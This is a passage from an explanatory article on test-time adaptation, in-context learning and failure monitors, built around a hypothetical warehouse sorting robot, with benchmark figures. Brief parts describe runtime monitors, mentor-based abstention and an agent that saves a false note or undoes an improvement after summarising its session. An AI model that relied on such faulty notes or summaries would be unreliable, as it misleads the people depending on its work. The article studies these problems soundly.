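The loss falls if $g_m \cdot g_s$ is positive and rises if it is negative. An installer can't check the sign on B's unlabelled parcels, because computing $g_m$ requires the correct labels.

The choice of side task therefore matters. On video frames, Sun and colleagues found that single-picture training raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left aeroplanes at 70.2%. These figures are rough because the classes averaged fewer than 40 clips. The researchers suggest that rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes, which can appear at many angles. Parcels seen from above have the same problem, since a box on a belt has no right way up.

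A robot can get more suitable labels from its own movements. PAD, one of the methods in the survey by Niu and colleagues, trains a policy to infer the robot's action from successive observations. The robot records its commands, so it can continue this training at a new site without a person's help or a reward. This might help the sorter adapt to a tilted camera, because inferring the action depends on how the arm's movements appear in the image.

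### Training a model in advance to adapt

Tent can adapt an existing model, even one that wasn't trained to adapt. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, instead train a model to make good use of unlabelled inputs. Their main example is a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". A post by Stanford AI Lab explains that the writer's other characters can show which it is. If the writer's other "2"s have no loop, the ambiguous character is probably an "a".

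Training imitates the arrival of new writers. The program picks one writer from the training data and gives the model a batch of that writer's characters without their labels. The model adapts to the batch and predicts every character in it. The program uses the labels only after this, to score the predictions, and adjusts both the model and the way it adapts to improve the score. MAML also optimises performance after adaptation, but its adaptation step uses labels.

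The simplest version of adaptation re-estimates the normalisation averages. Another uses a second network to summarise each input as a list of numbers, then gives the average of these lists to the main model as extra information.

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 35 writers who were absent from the training data. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 80.1%, and re-estimating the averages raised it to 81.1%. Training the model in advance for that step raised it to 85.7%. Each method's accuracy on its worst writer was 62.9%, 66.9% and 72.6%, respectively. In the ambiguous example, the adaptive model still predicted "2" when given two unlabelled characters but switched to "a" when given 50.

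A supplier with labelled data from many warehouses could train a sorter in the same way. Suppose a dark smudge is usually dirt at sites where most parcels are smudged, but usually a blurred "fragile" sticker at sites where the other parcels are clean. The model could learn to interpret a smudge by looking at the rest of the batch. Zhang and colleagues note that knowing the distribution of inputs, here the pictures at a site, doesn't help at all if it varies from site to site independently of the right answers.

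### Two warehouses with identical pictures

No improvement to these methods can remove that limitation. Warehouse B might apply the customs rule to the padded envelopes, which make up 8% of parcels, or it might sort them by postcode as A does. The labelled data from A and the unlabelled pictures from B would be the same in either case.

An adaptation method that uses only these data must produce the same model $f$ in both worlds, or choose at random with the same probabilities. For any padded envelope, its answer can be right in at most one world. If $R_1(f)$ and $R_2(f)$ are the error rates in the two worlds and $u$ is the share of parcels whose right answers differ, then

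$$R_1(f) + R_2(f) \ge u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max\{R_1(f), R_2(f)\} \ge \frac{u}{2}$$

Every method therefore has an error rate of at least 4% in one of these worlds. If the question has two possible answers and the worlds disagree about every parcel, this minimum is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Taking a million more pictures wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Ben-David and co-authors proved formal versions of this argument in 2010, the same year as the error bound whose last term can't be measured from unlabelled data.

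The argument applies even if the rule stays the same. Warehouse A never handled cardboard tubes, so its data can't show whether the suction cup would hold them or slip off. Pictures of tubes waiting on the belt could be identical in either case.

A method can succeed only by assuming that some worlds are more likely than others. How believable that is depends on what has changed.

| Assumption | New camera | New products | New customer rule |
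|---|---|---|---|
| Features have only shifted or stretched, and the mix of parcels is similar (re-estimating averages) | Plausible for brightness, doubtful for a new angle | Doubtful, because the mix itself often changes | No help, because the pictures stay the same |
| Similar parcels share an answer, and the model's confident answers are mostly right (entropy) | Plausible if accuracy is still fairly high | Doubtful for goods unlike the old ones | False for the parcels the rule affects |
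| Doing better at the side task improves the main one (test-time training) | Plausible if the task depends on the camera's view | Depends on whether the task involves the relevant property | Very unlikely, because the side task doesn't involve the rule |
| Pictures indicate the right answers in the same way as at the training sites (adaptive risk minimisation) | Plausible after training with many cameras | Plausible if similar goods appeared in training | Plausible only if sites with that rule look different |

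A small amount of outside information can be more useful than any of these assumptions. With one correctly labelled padded envelope, the installer would know which of the two worlds B is in. In their survey, Niu and colleagues recommend using feedback from people, tools or the environment when errors have serious consequences and the feedback is reliable. At B, that feedback could come from a pressure sensor for picks and from a person's decision for customs parcels.

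The September 2026 survey finds no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation, only theorems that cover particular methods under particular conditions. One theorem bounds the error of a model that retrains on its own predictions as conditions change, if each change is small. The bound could apply when a lens gradually gets dirty, but not when a technician replaces the camera.

### Single parcels, mixed deliveries and long runs

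The sorter normally receives one parcel at a time, which is a problem for methods that calculate averages. The mean of a single value is the value itself, so subtracting it would turn the feature in the first example into 0 for every parcel. Image networks also average over positions within a picture, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Using more parcels makes the mean more accurate. If the standard deviation is 2, the standard error of the mean is 1 with four parcels and 0.25 with 64.

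The robot could wait for 64 parcels or update a running average. Zhang and colleagues tried the running average with two versions of their method and came close to full accuracy within 10 inputs on rotated digits and 25 on degraded photographs. The single-picture version of test-time training needs neither, but it takes ten training steps for every picture.

A larger batch helps only if it is representative. Wang et al. and Sun et al. both shuffled their test pictures, but a lorry may bring several hundred similar bags from one sender. Re-estimating the averages during that delivery could erase the difference between bags and boxes, as in the example where every parcel was a bag. If pictures from the old and new cameras arrive together, the shared average fits neither.

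Errors can also build up over time, because a wrong prediction changes the weights, which can make the next prediction worse. Niu and colleagues cite work showing that prolonged entropy minimisation can reverse its early gains. They also cite work that links collapse to how often the model predicts wrongly and how fast it updates.

Adaptation can continue to work over a long run. In the online test by Sun and colleagues, accuracy on degraded photographs was still rising after 50,000 pictures, and accuracy on the originals showed no visible decline. But each run contained only one kind of damage, and a warehouse that handles 10,000 parcels a day would reach 50,000 pictures in just five days.

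One safeguard is to restore the original weights at regular intervals, such as every night. This limits the damage from a bad update but discards anything useful the model has learned since the last reset. Other methods keep the weights close to their original values or undo updates that seem harmful. An operator can also use a risk monitor to watch for rising error while the model adapts.

### What adaptation costs in time

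Most comparisons of these methods give the model unlimited time to adapt before the next pictures arrive. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured the effect of limiting that time. It tested nine methods on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage, in shuffled batches of 64, and reset each method before each new kind of damage.

The table compares four of the methods with an unadapted model. ETA is a version of EATA, and SHOT-IM uses SHOT's reward for confident but varied predictions. The first column gives accuracy without a time limit. The other columns give the useful accuracy that remained under the strictest version of each limit.

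| Method | No time limit | Batches arrive every 39.9 ms | Answers lose half their value at 50 ms | One second of adaptation, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Re-estimating averages | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |

Sreeram and colleagues identify a different failure under each limit. When batches arrive at a fixed rate, a slow method misses some of them, which they call availability collapse. Tent took 97 ms per batch, so it handled only 41% of the batches. It classified 40.3% of the pictures in those batches correctly, which was 16.6% of all the pictures.

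When late answers count for less, slow methods lose accuracy. ETA's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 7.2%, while re-estimating the averages kept most of its accuracy because it added about one millisecond per batch. But even without a time limit, re-estimating the averages lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1% on photographs with one kind of blur.

These two limits, which correspond to about 1,600 pictures a second, are much stricter than a parcel sorter's. An arm that picks a parcel every few seconds has plenty of time for Tent's extra 56 ms. A policy that corrects the arm's movement many times a second has less time to spare, and the LIBERO-MOR tests showed that delays make it fail more often. Memory may be a tighter limit than time on a small on-board computer. Niu and colleagues report that Tent needed 5,165 MB on one widely used image model, compared with 832 MB without adaptation.

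The third failure, harmful adaptation, matters more for warehouse B. An installer might let the sorter adapt briefly and then freeze it, so that the model in use is the one that passed the trial. In the test with one second of adaptation, five of the six methods that train by gradient steps fell to 0.1% accuracy after freezing, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Sreeram and colleagues trace this to the normalisation averages. While adapting, the models used averages from the current batch, but once frozen, they switched to running averages based on too little data to have settled. SHOT-IM kept the averages from its original training and remained at 32.2%. An installer therefore has to test the sorter after freezing it, because this fault may not show up in its accuracy during adaptation.

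## Adapting from recent observations and instructions without retraining

A robot can also adapt without any change to its weights, if its input includes more than the current picture. Write $o_t$ for what the robot observes now, $\theta$ for its weights, and $c_t$ for its context, meaning everything else it receives, such as a record of its recent movements or a written instruction. The policy then chooses

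$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, c_t)$$

The model uses the same weights at warehouse B as at A, and only the context differs. The person who talked π0.7 through the air fryer task adapted the robot this way. No training is needed at the new site, and clearing the context undoes the adaptation. But the model must already have learned to use such context during its original training.

### Updating weights or remembering the last second

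*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) compares this approach with rapid weight updates on legged robots. A network predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and a proposed action $a_t$, and a planner searches for actions with good predicted results. When a leg breaks, the predictions become less accurate, so the robot gets evidence of the change at every time step without human labels.

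One version, GrBAL, corrects the weights with a single gradient step on the last $M$ time steps. The other, ReBAL, keeps the weights fixed and stores recent history in a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that the network updates as it goes:

$$\text{GrBAL:}\;\; \theta_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{last } M}(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{ReBAL:}\;\; h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

Training prepares both versions for this. The program takes $M+K$ consecutive recorded steps, lets the model adapt to the first $M$, and scores its predictions only on the next $K$. For a simulated two-legged runner, $M$ and $K$ were both 32.

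In simulation, GrBAL did better overall, while ReBAL did well where a longer history made it easier to estimate the robot's surroundings. Because real trials are expensive, the team tested only GrBAL on a small six-legged robot. They recorded about half an hour of random movement on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot then coped with a missing leg, new slopes, a load to pull and errors in its estimated position, none of which had occurred in training. An ordinary predictor that was also updated with gradient steps during use did much worse, so most of the benefit came from training the model in advance to adapt.

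These results favour weight updates, but they come from small networks with a few hours of data. The two versions are also more alike than they seem, because GrBAL returns to its original weights after every time step. *Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) lists this as a limitation. The robot doesn't get better at handling a slippery slope, however many times it meets one.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation, step by step

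In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used only recent history to adapt a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to new ground. The robot had to adjust within a fraction of a second, because even a few minutes of practice on rocks with the wrong gait could damage it. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, is trained entirely in a simulator, in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator tells the policy things that a real robot can't easily measure. These amount to 17 numbers, which describe the friction, the height of the ground, the payload and its position, and the strength of each of the 12 motors. A small network $\mu$ compresses these facts, $e_t$, into eight numbers, $z_t$. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

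$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, with rewards for moving forward and penalties for wasted effort, hard footfalls and slipping. Because the policy receives $z_t$ as input, it can learn one gait for slippery ground and another for a heavy load, instead of a single cautious gait for all conditions.

A real floor doesn't come with a list of these facts. In the second phase, another network, $\phi$, therefore learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

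$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50}, a_{t-50}, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

This is possible because a leg's response to a command depends on the load and the ground. The true $z_t$ is available in simulation, so every training example includes the correct answer. As in DAgger, the examples come from runs in which the robot acts on $\phi$'s imperfect estimates, so $\phi$ also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, $\phi$ updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second, both with fixed weights.

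Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with several alternatives in simulation. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second on average.

| Controller | What it knows about the hidden conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The true values | 76.2% |
| RMA | An estimate of $z_t$ from the last half second | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | Nothing, but it trained to cope with the whole range | 62.4% |
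| System identification | An estimate of the physical facts themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA without $\phi$ | Nothing | 52.1% |
| Optimising $z_t$ by trial and error | What it learns from 40,000 samples of practice | 41.7% |

RMA scored within three points of a controller that was given the true physical conditions. Estimating those conditions directly worked much less well. Different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movement, and then recent history isn't enough to distinguish them. $\phi$ doesn't have to distinguish them, because it estimates only what the policy uses. The low score for trial and error is weak evidence about slower methods in general, since few of them could keep up with conditions that change every second.

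In real-world tests, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 90% of runs over an oily plastic sheet, 80% across piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% down the stairs of a hiking trail. It also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although it had trained with payloads of at most 6 kg. With the adaptation module $\phi$ switched off, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but didn't move forward.

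Each indoor figure comes from only five trials, so a reported 100% is weak evidence of reliability. The robot had no camera, so it could respond to a step only after its foot reached it. Some of its failures followed sudden drops on the stairs.

The sorter's arm could adapt to bags in a similar way. During training in simulation, the policy would be given each bag's weight and stiffness and how well the cup had sealed, and a second network would learn to infer what matters from the pressure sensor and the arm's movements. Each bag is different, so the network would have to form its estimate within a single lift. Building the simulator would be harder, because it would have to model sagging plastic well enough for the inferences to hold on real bags.

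### What two slips reveal about the floor

The network $\phi$ in effect does a calculation that statisticians call Bayesian inference. Suppose slippery and normal floors were equally common in training, and a slip is four times as likely on a slippery floor. After two slips, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{two slips})}{P(\text{normal} \mid \text{two slips})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times 4 \times 4 = 16$$

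The probability that the floor is slippery is therefore 16/17, or about 94%. This assumes that the slips are independent once we know whether the floor is slippery. If the first slip unbalanced the robot and caused the second, the probability is lower.

Nobody programs this formula into $\phi$. It follows from the way $\phi$ trains, which is to minimise its squared error. Let $z$ be 1 on slippery floors and 0 on normal ones, and let $p$ be the probability of a slippery floor given the recent history. The expected squared error of an estimate $\hat z$ is

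$$p\,(1-\hat z)^2 + (1-p)\,\hat z^2$$

Its derivative is $2(\hat z - p)$, so the best estimate is $\hat z = p$. A well-trained network would output 0.5 before any slips, 0.8 after one and 0.94 after two.

The inferred probability depends on how common each floor was in training. If only one training floor in 100 was slippery, the same two slips would raise the probability to just 14%, and the robot would keep its normal gait for too long. If a type of floor was absent from training, its starting probability is zero. Multiplying zero by 16 still gives zero, so the network can't infer that type of floor from any number of slips.

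A robot using RMA still walked on sand and foam, although the ground never gave way in training. No value of $z$ stood for sand, but the network could produce one that led to a suitable gait, presumably because sinking feet affect the legs in some of the same ways as conditions it had trained on. An unfamiliar condition is therefore less dangerous if it calls for a familiar response. For the sorter, a padded box may need the same grip as a stiff bag, but a cardboard tube may need one that the policy never learned.

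### Keeping more than half a second

Older evidence can matter too. Suppose the robot slips on 20% of footsteps on a slippery floor and 5% on a normal one. Each step without a slip multiplies the odds of a slippery floor by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. After two slips, it would take about 16 steps without a slip to bring the probability back to 50%, but a controller that keeps only half a second of history would have discarded the slips before then.

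Some later controllers keep a much longer history. LocoFormer, which Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal presented in 2025, uses a history that spans multiple attempts, including the falls that ended earlier ones. They trained it in simulation on many randomly generated robot bodies. They report that one model with fixed weights could control legged and wheeled robots it hadn't been trained on, and that in extreme cases it learned from early falls to move better on later attempts. RMA, in contrast, was trained for a single robot and couldn't use what happened in one fall to improve the next attempt.

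A longer history would also help with some problems at warehouse B. A slightly crooked camera stays in the same position from parcel to parcel, so the errors on the last 20 picks help predict the error on the next one. But the robot has to make those errors first, and 20 dropped parcels may be less acceptable to a customer than 20 falls are in a laboratory.

### Manuals, examples, records and notes

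A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step work with other software. Its context is mostly text. Suppose warehouse B uses one to handle parcels that the sorter can't route. The agent's context includes the customer's manual, which says that fragile parcels go to the staffed bench, and worked examples of how the staff complete a customs form. The agent can also search the company's records for earlier deliveries from the same sender and save notes for later, such as the bench's closing time.

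The Bayesian reading also applies to in-context learning, in which a few examples can show the model which of many familiar kinds of task it faces. A manual can do more, because it can use familiar words to describe a rule that was absent from training. For example, warehouse B's fragile rule is new to the model but uses words it learned in training, such as "fragile" and "bench".

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from supplied text that is new to them. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or a table of experimental results, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Tasks have 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. In a check without the supplied material, the success rate was below 1%, so prior knowledge alone was rarely enough.

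The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. These results are low partly because the scoring was strict, as it was when a household robot had to put away every toy for an attempt to count. But a real workflow can be equally strict. For example, one wrong field on a customs form may delay the parcel.

In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use that command, but its safe alternative left out the documented request for airspace clearance and didn't enter the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

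Dou and colleagues found that such omissions were common. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the material, and 60% to 66% involved misusing it. Many failures involved both. Stronger models ignored less of the material but misused it about as much. Success also fell as the input grew longer, so adding every old record to an agent's context could make the agent less reliable.

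The form of the material also mattered. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks based on regulations, which resemble a reference manual, but 16.8% of tasks that required finding a pattern in observational records. Warehouse B would therefore do better to write down the rule for fragile items than to rely on the agent to infer it from last month's sorting records.

Newer models and methods have raised the scores, though the known gains are modest. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows leaderboards, later reported that GPT-5.4 ranked first among 36 entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth with 20.8%, up from 15.8% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. *From Context to Skills* (2026) first has a model turn the supplied material into written skills, then adds these to the input. This raised GPT-5.1 from 21.1% to 25.8%, but GPT-5.1 had scored 23.7% in the original test, so the gain over its best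 earlier result is only about two points.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 12 representative methods gave limited gains over simply supplying the full text. Missing information doesn't seem to be the cause, because the study traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to the task or its material, mostly to explicit statements.

These results are for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and their successors may do better. GPT-5.1 graded every answer, and human checkers agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample of 100. That agreement is high enough to show that the tasks were hard, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a point or two.

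### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models are hard to use as employees because they don't improve with practice. He had spent perhaps 100 hours building tools to edit transcripts and choose clips, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. A human editor who starts at that level gets better by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience likes. A model may learn his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

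Patel doubts that written notes can replace this kind of learning. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written advice. He also saw Claude Code, a programming agent, undo an improvement after compressing its session into a summary that left out the reason for the change. He gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person by 2032. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

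The opposing view is that models can do most of this adapting through better use of context. Dou and colleagues argue that a model with the relevant knowledge in its context can specialise at once, without the expense of fine-tuning or the risk of forgetting. Shunyu Yao, a CL-bench researcher and Tencent's chief AI scientist, calls context the most critical factor for businesses and individuals, because models are getting better at turning complex inputs into useful outputs. He says this in a conversation that appears in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). Tencent sells AI services to businesses, so he has an interest in this view, and his team's own benchmark shows that models were still far from using context well.

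The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a position between these two in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agrees that learning on the job is valuable but thinks many agents fail for other reasons, such as getting confused on tasks that take a person a few hours. He considers human practice and reinforcement learning fundamentally similar. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to improve, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also finds it plausible that continual learning will develop from in-context learning.

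Snorkel AI's 2026 benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench*, tests whether systems working through a sequence of related tasks benefit from the earlier ones. The highest-ranked system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with in-context learning and had an average reward of 0.196 and an average gain of 0.241. Other high-ranked systems also had positive gains, which is some evidence that models can improve from experience they receive as context.

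But the way a system stores that experience seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.4's average reward was 0.189 without a notepad, 0.104 with one, and 0.148 with Mem0, a separate memory tool. Sonnet averaged 0.132 with a notepad. This fits Patel's complaint that summaries lose useful details. But the comparison covers only six task sequences and doesn't include a human worker, so it can't show how far the systems are from learning as a person would.

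Agents are better at finding information than these scores might suggest. On Letta's *Context-Bench*, which asks agents to retrieve facts from files and reason about them, the best systems scored 83% in February 2026. The tests differ too much in difficulty and scoring to compare directly, but the gap is consistent with the errors in CL-bench, where models often had the right text in their context but used it incorrectly.

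Much of the disagreement depends on whether the knowledge a job requires fits into the context. The fragile rule fits in one sentence, but a written summary of Patel's saxophone lesson leaves out the sound and feel of playing. RMA shows that context need not be text, since its robot adjusts its gait from half a second of sensor readings that would be hard to put into words. But the robot had trained on a wide range of similar conditions, and it retained nothing for later use. An experienced sorter at warehouse B adjusts during a single lift and still remembers a month later which sender's bags tend to split.

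A long context also adds computing costs each time a model reads it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The material in CL-bench averaged 10,400 tokens per task. If an agent reread that much for each of 10,000 parcels a day, it would process 104 million tokens. If it handled only the 2% of parcels that the sorter couldn't route, it would process about two million. Fine-tuning could train a stable workflow into the model's weights and shorten the input, but the supplier would have to repeat it whenever the workflow changed.

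Saved notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent finds the staffed bench closed one Friday and writes that it is always closed on Fridays, it may rely on that false note during every later shift. A supervisor can read the note and delete it, but an error that retraining has spread across millions of weights is much harder to find and remove.

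## Noticing unfamiliar conditions and asking for help

However well a supplier adapts the sorter, warehouse B will sometimes receive a parcel that the robot can't handle. The robot can pass it to a person, but only if a program called a monitor detects the problem first.

### Four problems that can occur separately

A monitor may check for an unusual input, a change in the whole stream of inputs, a wrong answer from the model, or a task that is going wrong. Any one of these can happen without the others.

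| Event at warehouse B | Unusual input | Changed stream | Wrong answer | Failing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box arrives in holographic gift wrap, and the robot sorts it correctly | Yes | No | No | No |
| The share of familiar bags rises from 10% to 15%, and the robot handles them all | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model labels an ordinary bag as a box, but the arm still puts it in the right chute | No | No | Yes | No |
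| A suction cup tears while lifting an ordinary box, which falls | No | No | No | Yes |

An installer who buys a monitor for one of these problems may therefore get no warning of the others. The customs rule is a serious example, because the padded envelopes look exactly as they did at warehouse A and arrive in the same numbers. Only a monitor that checks the model's answers against outside information could detect that the envelopes are in the wrong chutes.

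### Distances, classifiers and confidence

To score how unusual a parcel is, a program can measure how far its features lie from the average of the training data. Suppose parcels at A have an average length of 30 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and an average weight of 2 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If length and weight vary independently, a suitable distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{length}-30}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{weight}-2}{1}\right)^2}$$

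A 1 kg cardboard tube 100 cm long has a distance of about 7.1. If both features follow a bell curve, only 5% of A's parcels have a distance above 2.45, so the tube is clearly unusual.

This score fails if A handled only small envelopes and large boxes. A medium-sized parcel would then be close to the average but unlike anything in the training data. A density score avoids this by estimating how many training examples lie near the new one. Neither score can detect a difference that the features leave out, such as whether a bag's contents have slid to one end.

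Developers can check for a change in the stream by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, as they do to estimate importance weights. If it does no better than guessing on held-out pictures, it has found no difference. When the share of bags rises from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes, even the best possible classifier is right only 52.5% of the time. Developers would need about 3,600 held-out pictures to put that result three standard errors above 50%, and no single bag would reveal the change. A new belt colour, however, could raise the classifier's accuracy to 100% without affecting the sorting.

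The simplest sign of a wrong answer is low confidence, usually measured by the probability the model gives to its top answer. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of this measure on 15 language models and five multiple-choice datasets. Models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, but their confidence still helped predict which answers were right, and did so better in more capable models.

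These results are compatible because a score can rank answers well even if its values are wrong. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong, a threshold of 0.85 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. An installer therefore has to choose the threshold using checked answers instead of relying on the model's stated percentages. A threshold chosen at warehouse A may also be wrong for B, where the new camera could lower the model's confidence on every parcel.

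### Detecting that a robot's task is failing

A robot's task unfolds over many steps, so a monitor can raise an alarm before the task fails. *SAFE* (2025) looks for signs of failure in the internal features of a vision-language-action model. At each step, it takes the numbers from the model's final layer, before the model turns them into actions, and combines them into one vector $e_t$. A small network then computes a failure score from the vectors so far.

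*SAFE* compares two designs for this network. One scores each vector separately and adds up the scores over time. The other is an LSTM, a network that updates a memory at every step, so the order of events can affect the score. Both have only one or two layers, because a larger network might memorise the training tasks and fail on new ones. The approach needs recordings of both failed and successful runs, but a supplier may have few recordings of failures from a site the robot has just moved to.

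*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successful runs. Its first stage learns a score for how much the current situation differs from those runs, and its second uses a statistical method, conformal prediction, to set a threshold for each moment of the task. One version of the score, RND, compares the outputs of two networks. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. Because the second network was not trained on unfamiliar situations, the two outputs tend to differ more there.

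In simulation, FAIL-Detect had an average balanced accuracy of about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs a detector flags and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag. This figure uses the best results among several candidate scores, and an installer wouldn't know in advance which score would do best. On average, the best detection times were shorter than the time a successful run takes, so an operator might be able to step in before the task ends. But FAIL-Detect raises a false alarm when a successful run looks unusual.

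### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the sorter fails on 1% of parcels, and its monitor flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes. Of 10,000 parcels, 100 fail and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that the robot handles correctly. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

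This is the base-rate problem. When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, in which case fewer than 3% of alarms would be real.

The same monitor is more useful in the robot's first days at B. If the robot fails on 10% of parcels during that time, two thirds of the alarms are real. As the robot adapts and fails less often, a smaller share of the alarms are real, and the staff may begin to ignore them.

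A monitor can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. If a worker takes ten seconds to check each one, the 585 alarms take about 98 minutes, or 65 seconds for each failure caught. That time is worth spending to keep a parcel from going to the wrong city, but not to prevent a dropped box that takes a minute to clear.

### Finding one cause across many machines

A supplier with many robots can learn more from the pattern of alarms than from any single alarm. Suppose the alarm rate across its fleet rises from 5% to 6%. Each robot records its camera model, software version and time of day with every alarm. A program searches these records and finds that the rate is 15% for parcels handled after sunset by robots with one camera model. These make up a tenth of all parcels, and the rate for the rest is still 5%. In 1,000 parcels from the affected group, the supplier would expect about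 50 alarms but sees 150, far more than chance would explain.

Nazar, a research system for models on mobile devices, automates this kind of search. Devices flag inputs that the model seems to handle badly, and a central server looks for attributes they share. Nazar then adapts the model separately for each cause, without asking users for labels. This avoids changing models that still work, and it makes test-time adaptation safer because inputs with different problems don't share one set of averages.

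The search can find only causes that the devices record, and it can pick out the wrong one. If the supplier installed the new camera only at warehouses with many bags, the records can't show whether the camera or the bags caused the alarms. An engineer could find out by moving one of the new cameras to a warehouse that handles mostly boxes.

### Plaut's case for asking a mentor

Plaut argues that distribution shift is inevitable for any system that works in a varied and changing world. Developers can't include every situation in training, and some situations don't yet exist when training ends. A model also can't always generalise correctly, because its training data can leave the correct behaviour underspecified. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is in the way, nothing in the robot's data shows whether breaking the vase would be good,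 bad or unimportant.

Having a person constantly watch each robot becomes impractical with many robots, and people may react too slowly. A second AI system used as a monitor might also misgeneralise. Plaut therefore wants systems to detect their own uncertainty and ask for help from a mentor, a person or expert system that can take over or demonstrate the right action. Until help arrives, the system should do nothing or follow a safe fallback.

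He and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still avoiding enemies. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when it should do so.

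Several established detectors of unusual inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask for help. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually face. Asking when the agent had low confidence in its next action worked better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the picture. At 1% per step, an agent that finished in 50 steps would have a 39% chance of asking, while one still stuck after 300 steps would have a 95% chance.

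The rule works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm there, so the agent can waste time before asking for help. It would be useless for a sorter that drops a fragile parcel down a chute within three seconds. Plaut acknowledges this limitation and describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

For agents without a mentor, his group tried a simpler form of abstention. They ran each of 12 language models as an agent on 144 simulated tasks, told the models they could quit, and listed the situations in which they must. Another language model scored the results on a scale of 0 to 3. The average safety score rose by 0.40 and the helpfulness score fell by 0.03. The test did not compare these instructions with a prompt that only urged caution, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement.

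### A guarantee against irreversible mistakes

Trial and error can't protect a system from a mistake it can make only once. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked buttons, and its first press permanently sets its reward to either 1 or 0 at every later step. No learning method can do better than guessing, because the agent finds out which button is right only by pressing one. The agent can avoid the problem by asking a mentor who knows which button is which.

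Plaut and his co-authors prove that a system can ask for less and less help and still do nearly as well as its mentor. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $R(T)$ the agent's expected shortfall in reward compared with the mentor, and $Q(T)$ the number of times it asks. Under their assumptions, there is an algorithm for which

$$\frac{R(T)}{T} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{Q(T)}{T} \to 0 \qquad\text{as } T \to \infty$$

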